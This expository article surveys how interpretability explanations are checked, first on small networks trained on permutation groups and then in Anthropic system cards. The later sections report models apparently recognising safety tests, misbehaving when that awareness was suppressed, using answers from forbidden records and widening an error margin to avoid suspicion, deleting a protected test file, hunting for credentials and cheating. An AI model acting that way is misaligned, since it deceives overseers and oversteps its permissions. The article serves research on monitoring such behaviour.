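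The main experiments used the group S5, which consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. (The triangle's moves are the same thing for three objects.) The network receives two rearrangements and gives each of the 120 candidates a score, and its answer is the candidate with the highest score. The explanations use three ideas:

- A **representation** assigns a matrix to each move, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined move. The triangle has a representation made of the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect the plane.
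- A **coset** is a batch of moves that agree in a particular way. Sorting the six moves by where they send the top corner gives three cosets of two moves each. Sorting them by which corner they bring to the top gives another three.
- A **ρ-set** (ρ is the Greek letter rho, the usual symbol for a representation) is a set of vectors that the matrices only swap among themselves. The arrows from the triangle's centre to its corners are an example. In S5, the simplest useful one has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

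Each network has a single hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons. Each neuron stores one number for each possible first input and one for each possible second input. It adds the two numbers that apply and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise (a rule called ReLU). The network multiplies that output by a fixed weight for each candidate and adds the result to the candidate's score.

### Multiplying matrices

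Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network converts its inputs *a* and *b* into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by the trace

tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and *c*⁻¹ is the move that undoes *c*. If *c* is the right answer, the three moves together leave everything alone. That gives the largest possible trace, which is 2 for the triangle, compared with 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation.

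This explanation predicts matrix entries in the stored numbers, the product ρ(*ab*) in the hidden layer, and traces in the scores. Chughtai and colleagues reported all three in a network trained on S5. Two representations accounted for almost all the variation in the stored numbers: the four-dimensional representation and one that records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Their traces accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores.

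The ablation results also agreed. Removing the four-dimensional ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer raised the network's loss from almost 0 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 it would get by treating all 120 candidates as equally likely. Keeping only the part of the scores that the traces predicted reduced the loss by 70 percent. The researchers found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups.

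### Testing for cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found that a typical neuron's stored numbers took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one). The matrix explanation had not predicted this pattern. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the group for six objects, over 99 percent of neurons showed it at least partly, and most showed it almost perfectly.

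They concluded that each neuron helps to test which coset the answer belongs to. On the triangle, one test might be whether the combined move sends the top corner to the left:

1. The first move sends the top corner somewhere, and the second move brings some corner to the left. The combined move sends top to left only if these are the same corner.
2. Give the top corner the value 0, the left −1 and the right 1. The neuron adds the value of the corner that the second move brings to the left, and subtracts the value of the corner where the first move sent the top.
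3. If the corners are the same, the sum is 0 and the neuron is inactive. If the sum is positive, the neuron raises the scores of candidates that send the top corner anywhere except left.
4. A negative sum also leaves the neuron inactive, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases.

There are nine such tests for the triangle, one for each starting and finishing corner, and together they identify the move. S5 needs 25.

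When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not follow the coset pattern, 126 of the 128 S5 networks were exactly as accurate as before. They also predicted the effects of several interventions. For example, they correctly predicted that reversing the sign of one input's stored numbers would ruin the network, because the values would no longer cancel, while reversing the sign of both inputs' numbers would do no harm.

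They could not find the matrix multiplication that Chughtai's team had reported, except in the representation that records whether a move is odd or even. They also explained why the scores resemble traces even if the network never computes one. A move's trace on the triangle is always the number of corners it keeps in place, minus 1. Counting the corners that a candidate and the right answer send to the same place therefore ranks the candidates exactly as the trace does. The scores did match the traces, but that match could not distinguish the two explanations. Finding ρ(*ab*) in the hidden layer could not distinguish them either, because the output weights have to read the answer from that layer however the network computes it.

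### Comparing vectors

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked at how the neurons fit together. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) In the triangle example, the values 0, −1 and 1 are the corners' horizontal positions. More generally, Wu and colleagues found that a corner's value is the dot product of its vector with a fixed vector *a*, which all the neurons in a circuit share. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors *b* and *b′* in the ρ-set, or sometimes several that share the work. If *y* is the first move and *x* the second, the score of candidate *z* is

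−Σ (*b*·ρ(*z*)*b′*) × ReLU(*b*·ρ(*x*)*a* − *a*·ρ(*y*)*b′*),

summed over all the pairs. The part inside the ReLU is the coset test from the previous example. The part before it is the output weight, which is lowest for candidates that send *b′* to *b*.

The table applies this formula to the triangle when both inputs leave it alone, so that the right answer also leaves it alone:

| Candidate | Corners kept in place | Trace | Score from the ρ-set formula |
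|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Swap top and left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap top and right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap left and right | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rotate, in either direction | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The formula gives the same six scores whichever two moves the network combines, but assigns them to different candidates. The right answer scores 1.5 higher than the runner-up. Traces account for 80 percent of the variance in these scores, so if the ρ-set explanation is right, traces should match a network's scores well but not perfectly. Chughtai's team measured 84.8 percent, which is consistent with that, though noise could also have caused the shortfall from 100 percent.

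Several of the earlier findings held up:

| Earlier claim | What Wu and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|
| Each neuron uses a single representation (Chughtai and colleagues) | True in every network they examined |
| Each neuron's stored numbers are constant on cosets (Stander and colleagues) | True in every network they examined |
| The neurons multiply matrices (Chughtai and colleagues) | Incomplete, because it doesn't say how the ReLUs do this |
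| Coset tests produce the right answer (Stander and colleagues) | Guaranteed only under extra conditions, which the networks did not closely meet |
| Cosets explain why each neuron uses a single representation (Stander and colleagues) | Only partly, because numbers that are constant on cosets can mix several representations |

A neuron could satisfy either of the two claims that held without satisfying the other. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's stored numbers satisfy both if and only if they come from a ρ-set. So both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

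The ρ-set explanation also accounts for a result that had puzzled Chughtai's team, which was that networks learned one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The favoured one has a ρ-set of five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons, which is most of the hidden layer. Wu and colleagues report that, across all the representations, networks more often learn those whose smallest ρ-set has fewer vectors. The evidence for this is weaker in the middle of the ranking, where Chughtai's team described three representations as learned about equally often, even though their smallest ρ-sets have 6, 10 and 12 vectors.

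### Interventions that succeed without the mechanism

The interventions that supported the coset explanation turned out to be weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add hours on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the whole group and the one containing only 0, so there are no useful cosets to test for. These networks are therefore a null model for the coset explanation. The table shows average accuracy after each intervention:

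| Intervention | S5 | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' stored numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Each intervention had the same kind of effect on both groups. The coset explanation had predicted these effects correctly, but other explanations would have predicted them too. Reversing one sign will ruin almost any network that relies on two numbers cancelling out.

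Stander and colleagues had particularly emphasized another intervention, which replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. This reduced the loss, and they thought the matrix explanation could not account for that. The same change also reduced the loss on the clock. ReLU(*t*) equals *t*/2 + |*t*|/2, and in the ρ-set formula the *t*/2 terms sum to zero across the neurons. Switching to |*t*| therefore doubles every score, which reduces the loss when the correct answer already has the highest score.

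### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would give more complete explanations higher scores. They used compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had developed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input.

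The researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. This minimum must never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only lead to a weak guarantee. A program that always returns 0 percent meets this requirement but is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. An explanation is good to the extent that it gives a high guarantee with little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that there is no agreed measure of an explanation's complexity, and treats compact proofs as a way to assess simplicity as well as accuracy.

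In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, trying every input took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and showed an average accuracy of 99.9 percent. A proof that used part of their explanation took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent. A proof that used more of the explanation took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70 percent, because the explanation did not match the weights exactly and the proof had to assume the worst case for every discrepancy.

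For the networks trained on S5, the program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the ρ-set formula exactly.
2. It finds the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong one in the idealised network. The scores are the same for every pair of inputs, apart from which candidates they belong to, so checking one of the 14,400 pairs is enough.
3. For each pair, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could depart from the idealised ones in a way that hurts the right answer.
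4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

In the triangle example, the margin is 1.5. If the right answer's score can be at most 0.6 lower in the real network and a wrong answer's at most 0.6 higher, the right answer still scores highest. If both limits are 0.8, the program can't guarantee this, although the network may still be right.

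Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks. A similar program based on the coset explanation could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent for any network. Wu and colleagues did not report a program for the matrix explanation, which doesn't specify how the ReLUs multiply matrices and so provides little detail to base a program on.

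The threefold saving leaves out the time needed to find the explanation, so it is not a practical saving. For each network, an automated procedure identified which representation and vectors each neuron used. The researchers ran it several times and kept the version with the best guarantee. Selecting the best version is harmless here because the program's guarantee is never too strong, however many versions someone tries. An ordinary score would have needed a correction for the repeated attempts.

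### What the other 55 networks mean

When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor guarantees, they found two ways in which many of them departed from the explanation. In some, the vector *a* was not the same for every neuron. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. One or both problems affected 45 networks. The average guarantee was 91.7 percent for the 55 networks with neither problem and 50.4 percent for all 100, which means that the 45 affected networks contributed practically nothing to the average. The results therefore divide as follows:

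| Networks | Guaranteed accuracy | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | At least 95% | Yes |
| 10 | Between about 54% and 77% on average | Apparently, since neither problem was found |
| 45 | Practically 0% | No |

The 45 networks in the last row still answered almost every question correctly, so they must combine rearrangements in a way the explanation doesn't cover. Those in which *a* varied tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training reached a poorer solution. The researchers speculate that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum with fewer terms.

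All 100 networks would have passed a presence check on their individual neurons, because every neuron used a single representation and its stored numbers were constant on cosets. But the full explanation fitted only about half of the networks. The rest combined their neurons differently, which the researchers say they discovered when they tried and failed to prove a guarantee.

However, a failed proof does not refute an explanation. For the ten networks in the middle row, the explanation may be right and the limits in step 3 too cautious. The coset explanation got 0 percent everywhere even though its central observation was true. This is partly because it leaves out too much, such as the exact output weights, and the program has to assume the worst about anything missing. The result also depends on the method chosen to turn the informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge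 that a better translation might have improved it.

They conclude that compact proofs and interventions complement each other. A high guarantee from a proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. With interventions, a failed prediction may count heavily against an explanation, while a successful one may also fit many others.

Even a high guarantee applies only to the quantity in the proof. Wu and colleagues also tried to prove a limit on the loss, which depends on how confident the network is as well as whether it is right, but got no meaningful result. A high guarantee also does not show that an explanation is the only correct one, because any other description that led to the same idealised network would have the same guarantee.

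### Beyond toy networks

The explanation was less successful even on other small groups. One such group is A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Of 100 networks trained on A5, 78 departed from the explanation in one of the two ways.

Larger networks bring a further problem, which Gross and colleagues had identified at the start. Every explanation leaves parts of the network unexplained. When nobody knows how these parts combine, a proof has to cover the worst case, and the possible error grows from one component to the next until the guarantee is useless.

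*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a general recipe, rather than writing each proof by hand, to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes many layers with one set of latents. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, this gave useful limits within single MLP layers but none for the whole model. One source of error is that several latents usually affect the same neuron, and the proof must account for their interaction. Training the crosscoder to let one latent dominate each neuron helped. In one layer, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron then preserved about 60 percent of the crosscoder's performance, up from 10 percent.

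Other researchers prove narrower claims. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches machine-checkable certificates to mechanisms extracted from individual transformer blocks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that findings made on a single input still hold when the input changes by a limited amount. It names circuits that span several attention heads as the next step.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved several properties of a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit decides whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The proof shows that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 specified prompts and that each of its three connections is needed for at least some of them. But Somani first had to change the model by removing its normalisation steps, replacing attention heads with short symbolic programs and retraining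 a few of the remaining parameters. Attempts to extract a small exact circuit without such changes failed. For the similar task of choosing the right closing bracket, the only exact circuit kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

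## Do the checks work on explanations of large deployed language models?

A deployed language model has too many possible inputs for researchers to test them all, as they did with the networks trained on S5, and nobody has a complete theory of the task it learned. The checks are therefore weaker, even though the explanations matter more. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. In these reports, Anthropic now uses internal features to explain what the model did in safety tests.

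### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include such evidence, and is the source of the steering result that Google DeepMind's team cited in support of pragmatic interpretability. The test put the model in 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model did not misbehave in any of them, but over 80 percent of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

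If the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, something inside it should represent being tested. To find candidates, Anthropic trained an SAE and compared the final model with an early snapshot, a copy saved during the later stages of training. It ranked the latents by how much more active they had become on the test material. For the 100 scenarios, the top latent was labelled "fake or suspicious content". "Machine-generated text" came ninth, but the top ten also included latents for JavaScript and for colons in structured data. The researchers went through lists like this one and chose four latents that suited the explanation, so the ranking alone is weak evidence for it. However, they measured activity for these scenarios only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing can't have caused the increase.

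They added six latents that they had found less systematically, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". They also made four directions by subtracting the activations on one piece of text from those on another. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed the 14 candidates one at a time, at every token. On the 100 scenarios, each one made the model remark on testing less often, and some also made it misbehave:

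| Test | Normal rate of remarks about testing | Normal misbehaviour | Misbehaviour with a candidate suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0–5% for most candidates, 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | — |

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same strength on the 100 scenarios. The random latents reduced the remarks by less and produced no misbehaviour. This control is a better comparison for the ten chosen latents than for the four directions made from text, because the researchers gave the latents a standard length but let the directions vary in length. They also tuned the strengths by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without garbling the output.

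In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files, but deleted them when researchers suppressed a direction for being tested. Its refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that the model can recognise a test without saying so. But it deleted the files without first reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering, and Anthropic concedes that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. Anthropic also can't rule out that some directions combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. It thinks this is less likely because neither the text used to derive the directions nor the latents' top examples seems to concern ethics.

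Anthropic also checked whether the four original latents predicted behaviour when nobody interfered. The final model remarked on testing too often for this analysis, so the researchers used the earlier snapshot and collected ten responses to each of the 100 prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents' activity distinguished good behaviour from bad only weakly, though better than chance. Measuring activity on the prompts alone made the prediction weaker still. (All ten responses to a prompt follow the same activations, so the second measurement can help explain why some scenarios go worse than others, but not why one scenario goes well one time and badly the next.)

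Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, and that the latents explain a small part of the variation between responses. Anthropic does not know how recognising a test improves behaviour. A test might make the model's ethical principles more salient, which would not require the model to be scheming.

### Turning activations into text

An SAE gives researchers a fixed list of latents to choose from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. It starts as two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single token and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and attempts to reconstruct the activations.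 Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the finished versions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are readable partly because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, the verbaliser may name a king who never appears in a text about a historical dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes rather than rely on single statements.

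The researchers checked several descriptions by other means. For the couplet about the rabbit, this time written by Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activations made "mouse" and "house" the most common final words. The steering worked only about half the time, but it is good evidence that the description reflected something the model uses.

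Another check involved training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data where someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Finding this data doesn't confirm the descriptions, because training on it could teach a model to answer in Russian even if the model represented nothing about the user's first language.

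A description saying that the model suspects it is being tested is harder to check, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared inputs that should arouse more or less suspicion. The verbaliser produced such descriptions more often on tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the verbaliser detects suspicion. But the verbaliser is itself a language model, and it could produce the same pattern by recognising from the activations that a text resembles a test, even if the model under study had drawn no such conclusion.

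### The 29 percent figure for Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, Anthropic reports signs of unspoken suspicion in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The researchers measured this in four steps:

1. They removed transcripts in which the scenario or the instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring.
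2. They ran a verbaliser at the token just before each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply.
3. They graded the descriptions for signs of suspicion, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".
4. They graded the model's own words separately, to find out whether it had mentioned a test.

The result depends heavily on what counts as one case:

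| Unit | Share with signs of suspicion |
|---|---|
| One turn by the model | 7.6%, mostly unspoken, with another 9.4% unclear |
| One conversation, as the model sees it | 28.7% unspoken |
| One whole investigation, which can contain several conversations | More than half |
| One turn in real coding sessions at Anthropic | About 0.3% |

The figure of 29 percent apparently comes from the second row, since Anthropic reports that 71.3 percent of conversations showed no unspoken suspicion. A conversation counts if even one turn shows such suspicion, so the figure doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 29 percent of the time. If turns showing suspicion were scattered at random, 27 percent of four-turn conversations would contain at least one. The figure for whole investigations may be high partly because some end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation openly.

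The coding sessions served as a control. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of suspicion, so the method rarely raises false alarms on ordinary programming. But the tests involve blackmail, shutdowns and crimes, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with similarly high stakes. Such conversations would be a better control.

The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. They illustrate unspoken suspicion with four conversations that both methods flagged. In one, the model plays a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace and refuses to help a user buy enriched uranium. The verbaliser's output was "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Most people reading the transcript would describe it similarly, so the description adds little unless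 it reflects what the model itself represented.

Suppressing such representations provides separate evidence that they matter. In an early version of the model, Anthropic suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched. This moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. Suppressing random control directions had smaller or nonsignificant effects. These controls were better than those for Sonnet 4.5 because the researchers made them in the same way as the tested directions, from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Even with a direction suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier models did normally.

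### Latents that were active during misbehaviour

Anthropic also used latents to screen training transcripts for problems such as deception and cheating. It flagged transcripts where the latents' activity exceeded the 99th percentile of a comparison set, and discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then reviewed the worst cases. Screening is less demanding than explanation because a reviewer can reject a false alarm by reading the transcript. Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

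Explaining a flagged case is harder. In one session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to sign some code and searched another program's memory for them. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Moderately amplifying this latent made the model search less, usually because it declined the task as unsafe, whereas amplification should have made it search more if the latent promoted the search. Suppressing the latent also reduced the search, but the model then carried on by ordinary means without considering the risky method. Knowing that the latent was present and affected behaviour would therefore not have been enough to tell whether it encouraged or discouraged the search. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the greater effect at high strengths.

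Negative results are just as hard to interpret, and Anthropic drew different conclusions from two of them. In one episode, the model's search retrieved the answer to its task from records it was not supposed to read. The model used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents had been active when it wrote the search, so Anthropic concluded that it had retrieved the answer by accident. In another episode, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify it. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 percent of tokens, but Anthropic found no active latent for awareness of a grader and suspected that the SAE was too limited to have learned one.

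Both conclusions may be right, but the first has better support. Latents for cheating activated in that episode once the answer appeared, so the SAE could detect something like cheating. Anthropic mentions no similar positive control for the missing grader latent.

### CHIVE and the transcript-only comparison

All these tools describe what is active inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions help predict what the model will do. Several of the researchers had helped develop the tools, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

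CHIVE is an automated system built to find behaviour whose causes can be checked. It collected 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out an unexpected behaviour in the responses. It then tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

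The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying. In some runs Opus could also query the model's activations up to five times, using one of three tools:

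- an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations
- a natural-language autoencoder
- an SAE, which lists the 15 most active latents at each chosen token, with their labels

None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. This held for Gemma and for a smaller model, Qwen3 8B. It also held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool.

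The tools did influence the predictions. In the randomNum case, the autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. But other outputs cancelled out the gains by omitting the relevant fact or being misleading. The outputs almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, though the transcript usually showed these already. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6 percent of cases, so the predictor mostly had to guess at causes from concepts that appeared near one another.

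These tools had done better in earlier studies of models that researchers had trained to hide a secret or a bad habit. Karvonen and colleagues think those cases were easier because the hidden concept shows up in the activations but not in the prompt, so it stands out. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, along with many other things that could have caused it.

### What the result means for system cards

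In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to extend the result too far. Most of the behaviours studied were simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas system cards discuss more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more distinctly. System cards also tend to focus on striking tool outputs, which may be more informative than average ones. Many statements in system cards are about what the model knew or believed, which can be worth knowing even if it didn't affect the model's behaviour.

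The researchers point out, however, that statements about belief often imply causal claims. In one of their examples, the statement that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so it is unclear how much the tools added. The researchers suggest stating which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tools.

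The study did not test steering or patching. It ruled out changes to the prompt, which would have given the predictor the answer, and changes to the activations, which would have come close to doing so. The result therefore weakens the evidence from descriptions of the concealment episodes much more than it weakens the evidence from the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5.

One defence of the tools is that they suggest explanations for researchers to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues also examined this defence, using four published cases from the work on natural-language autoencoders, including the Russian replies and the couplet. They report that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they wrote the descriptions knowing the causes, and the finding about couplets had been public since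 2025. The researchers who first studied the couplet had expected the opposite of what they found. Even so, a tool saves researchers little work if it only suggests explanations that a careful reader would have guessed.

Behavioural evidence still influences at least one of Anthropic's overall judgements more than mechanistic evidence does. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

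### Emotions or situations?

Some of the explanations of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour involve emotions. Anthropic finds a direction for an emotion by contrasting the model's activations on stories whose characters feel that emotion with its activations on other stories. The researchers call these directions representations of "functional emotions", meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

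In one experiment, Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and then let the model continue. Steering towards calm or relaxation made destructive actions more likely, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely. Positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions when the model was not steered. In separate tests, a direction for desperation became more active as the model repeatedly failed at a task, and less active once it had found a way to cheat.

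Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model may instead represent the kind of situation it is in, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction derived from emotional stories would partly match the direction for a situation. The "desperation" direction would then be an imperfect measure of having few options left. Steering with it could still work, but anyone who monitored only emotions would miss aspects of the situation that have no emotional counterpart.

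Peiris finds support for this in three odd results. Steering towards paranoia had the same effect as steering towards perfectionism, which is a personality trait, not an emotion. An earlier Anthropic study found that steering towards desperation increased cheating even though the model's writing showed no sign of desperation. When the model offered a false proof of something unprovable, its directions for hope and satisfaction became more active. The last result is weak evidence, because people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

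The two explanations predict different things in data that Anthropic either has or could easily collect:

| Test | If emotions drive the behaviour | If situations do | Published so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure emotion directions while the model conceals what it did | They are active, in step with the latents for concealment | They are flat while those latents are active | Only latents and verbaliser descriptions |
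| Compare the directions of the concealment latents with those for emotions | They overlap | They overlap little | Only the comparison for "unsafe and risky code" |
| Measure latents while the model fails and then cheats | Desperation rises before the latents for cheating | The latents rise before desperation or with it | Only the emotion directions |

Peiris ran none of these tests, so the dispute is about how to interpret Anthropic's published results. The one comparison of directions in the table doesn't settle the dispute. The ten emotion directions closest to the "unsafe and risky code" latent were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", which fits the idea that the latent includes disapproval. But the similarity was only about 0.13, so a single emotion direction accounts for less than 2 percent of the latent's squared length. Many emotion directions together could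 account for more.

The first test in the table would be the most informative for monitoring. If activation along the emotion directions did not change while the model concealed what it had done, a monitor that relied on them would miss an important kind of misbehaviour. This result would not rule out desperation as a cause of cheating, because different kinds of misbehaviour may have different causes. Peiris objects that allowing a different emotion for each kind makes the emotional explanation hard to refute. The rival explanation is also hard to refute if its supporters can choose a new situation to fit each result.

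The timing test is less decisive than Peiris suggests. Even if latents for the situation became active before desperation did, the situation might have caused the desperation, which then caused the cheating, roughly as we would say of a desperate person. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change the desperation direction while holding the situation latents fixed, then do the reverse, and see which change affects how often the model cheats.
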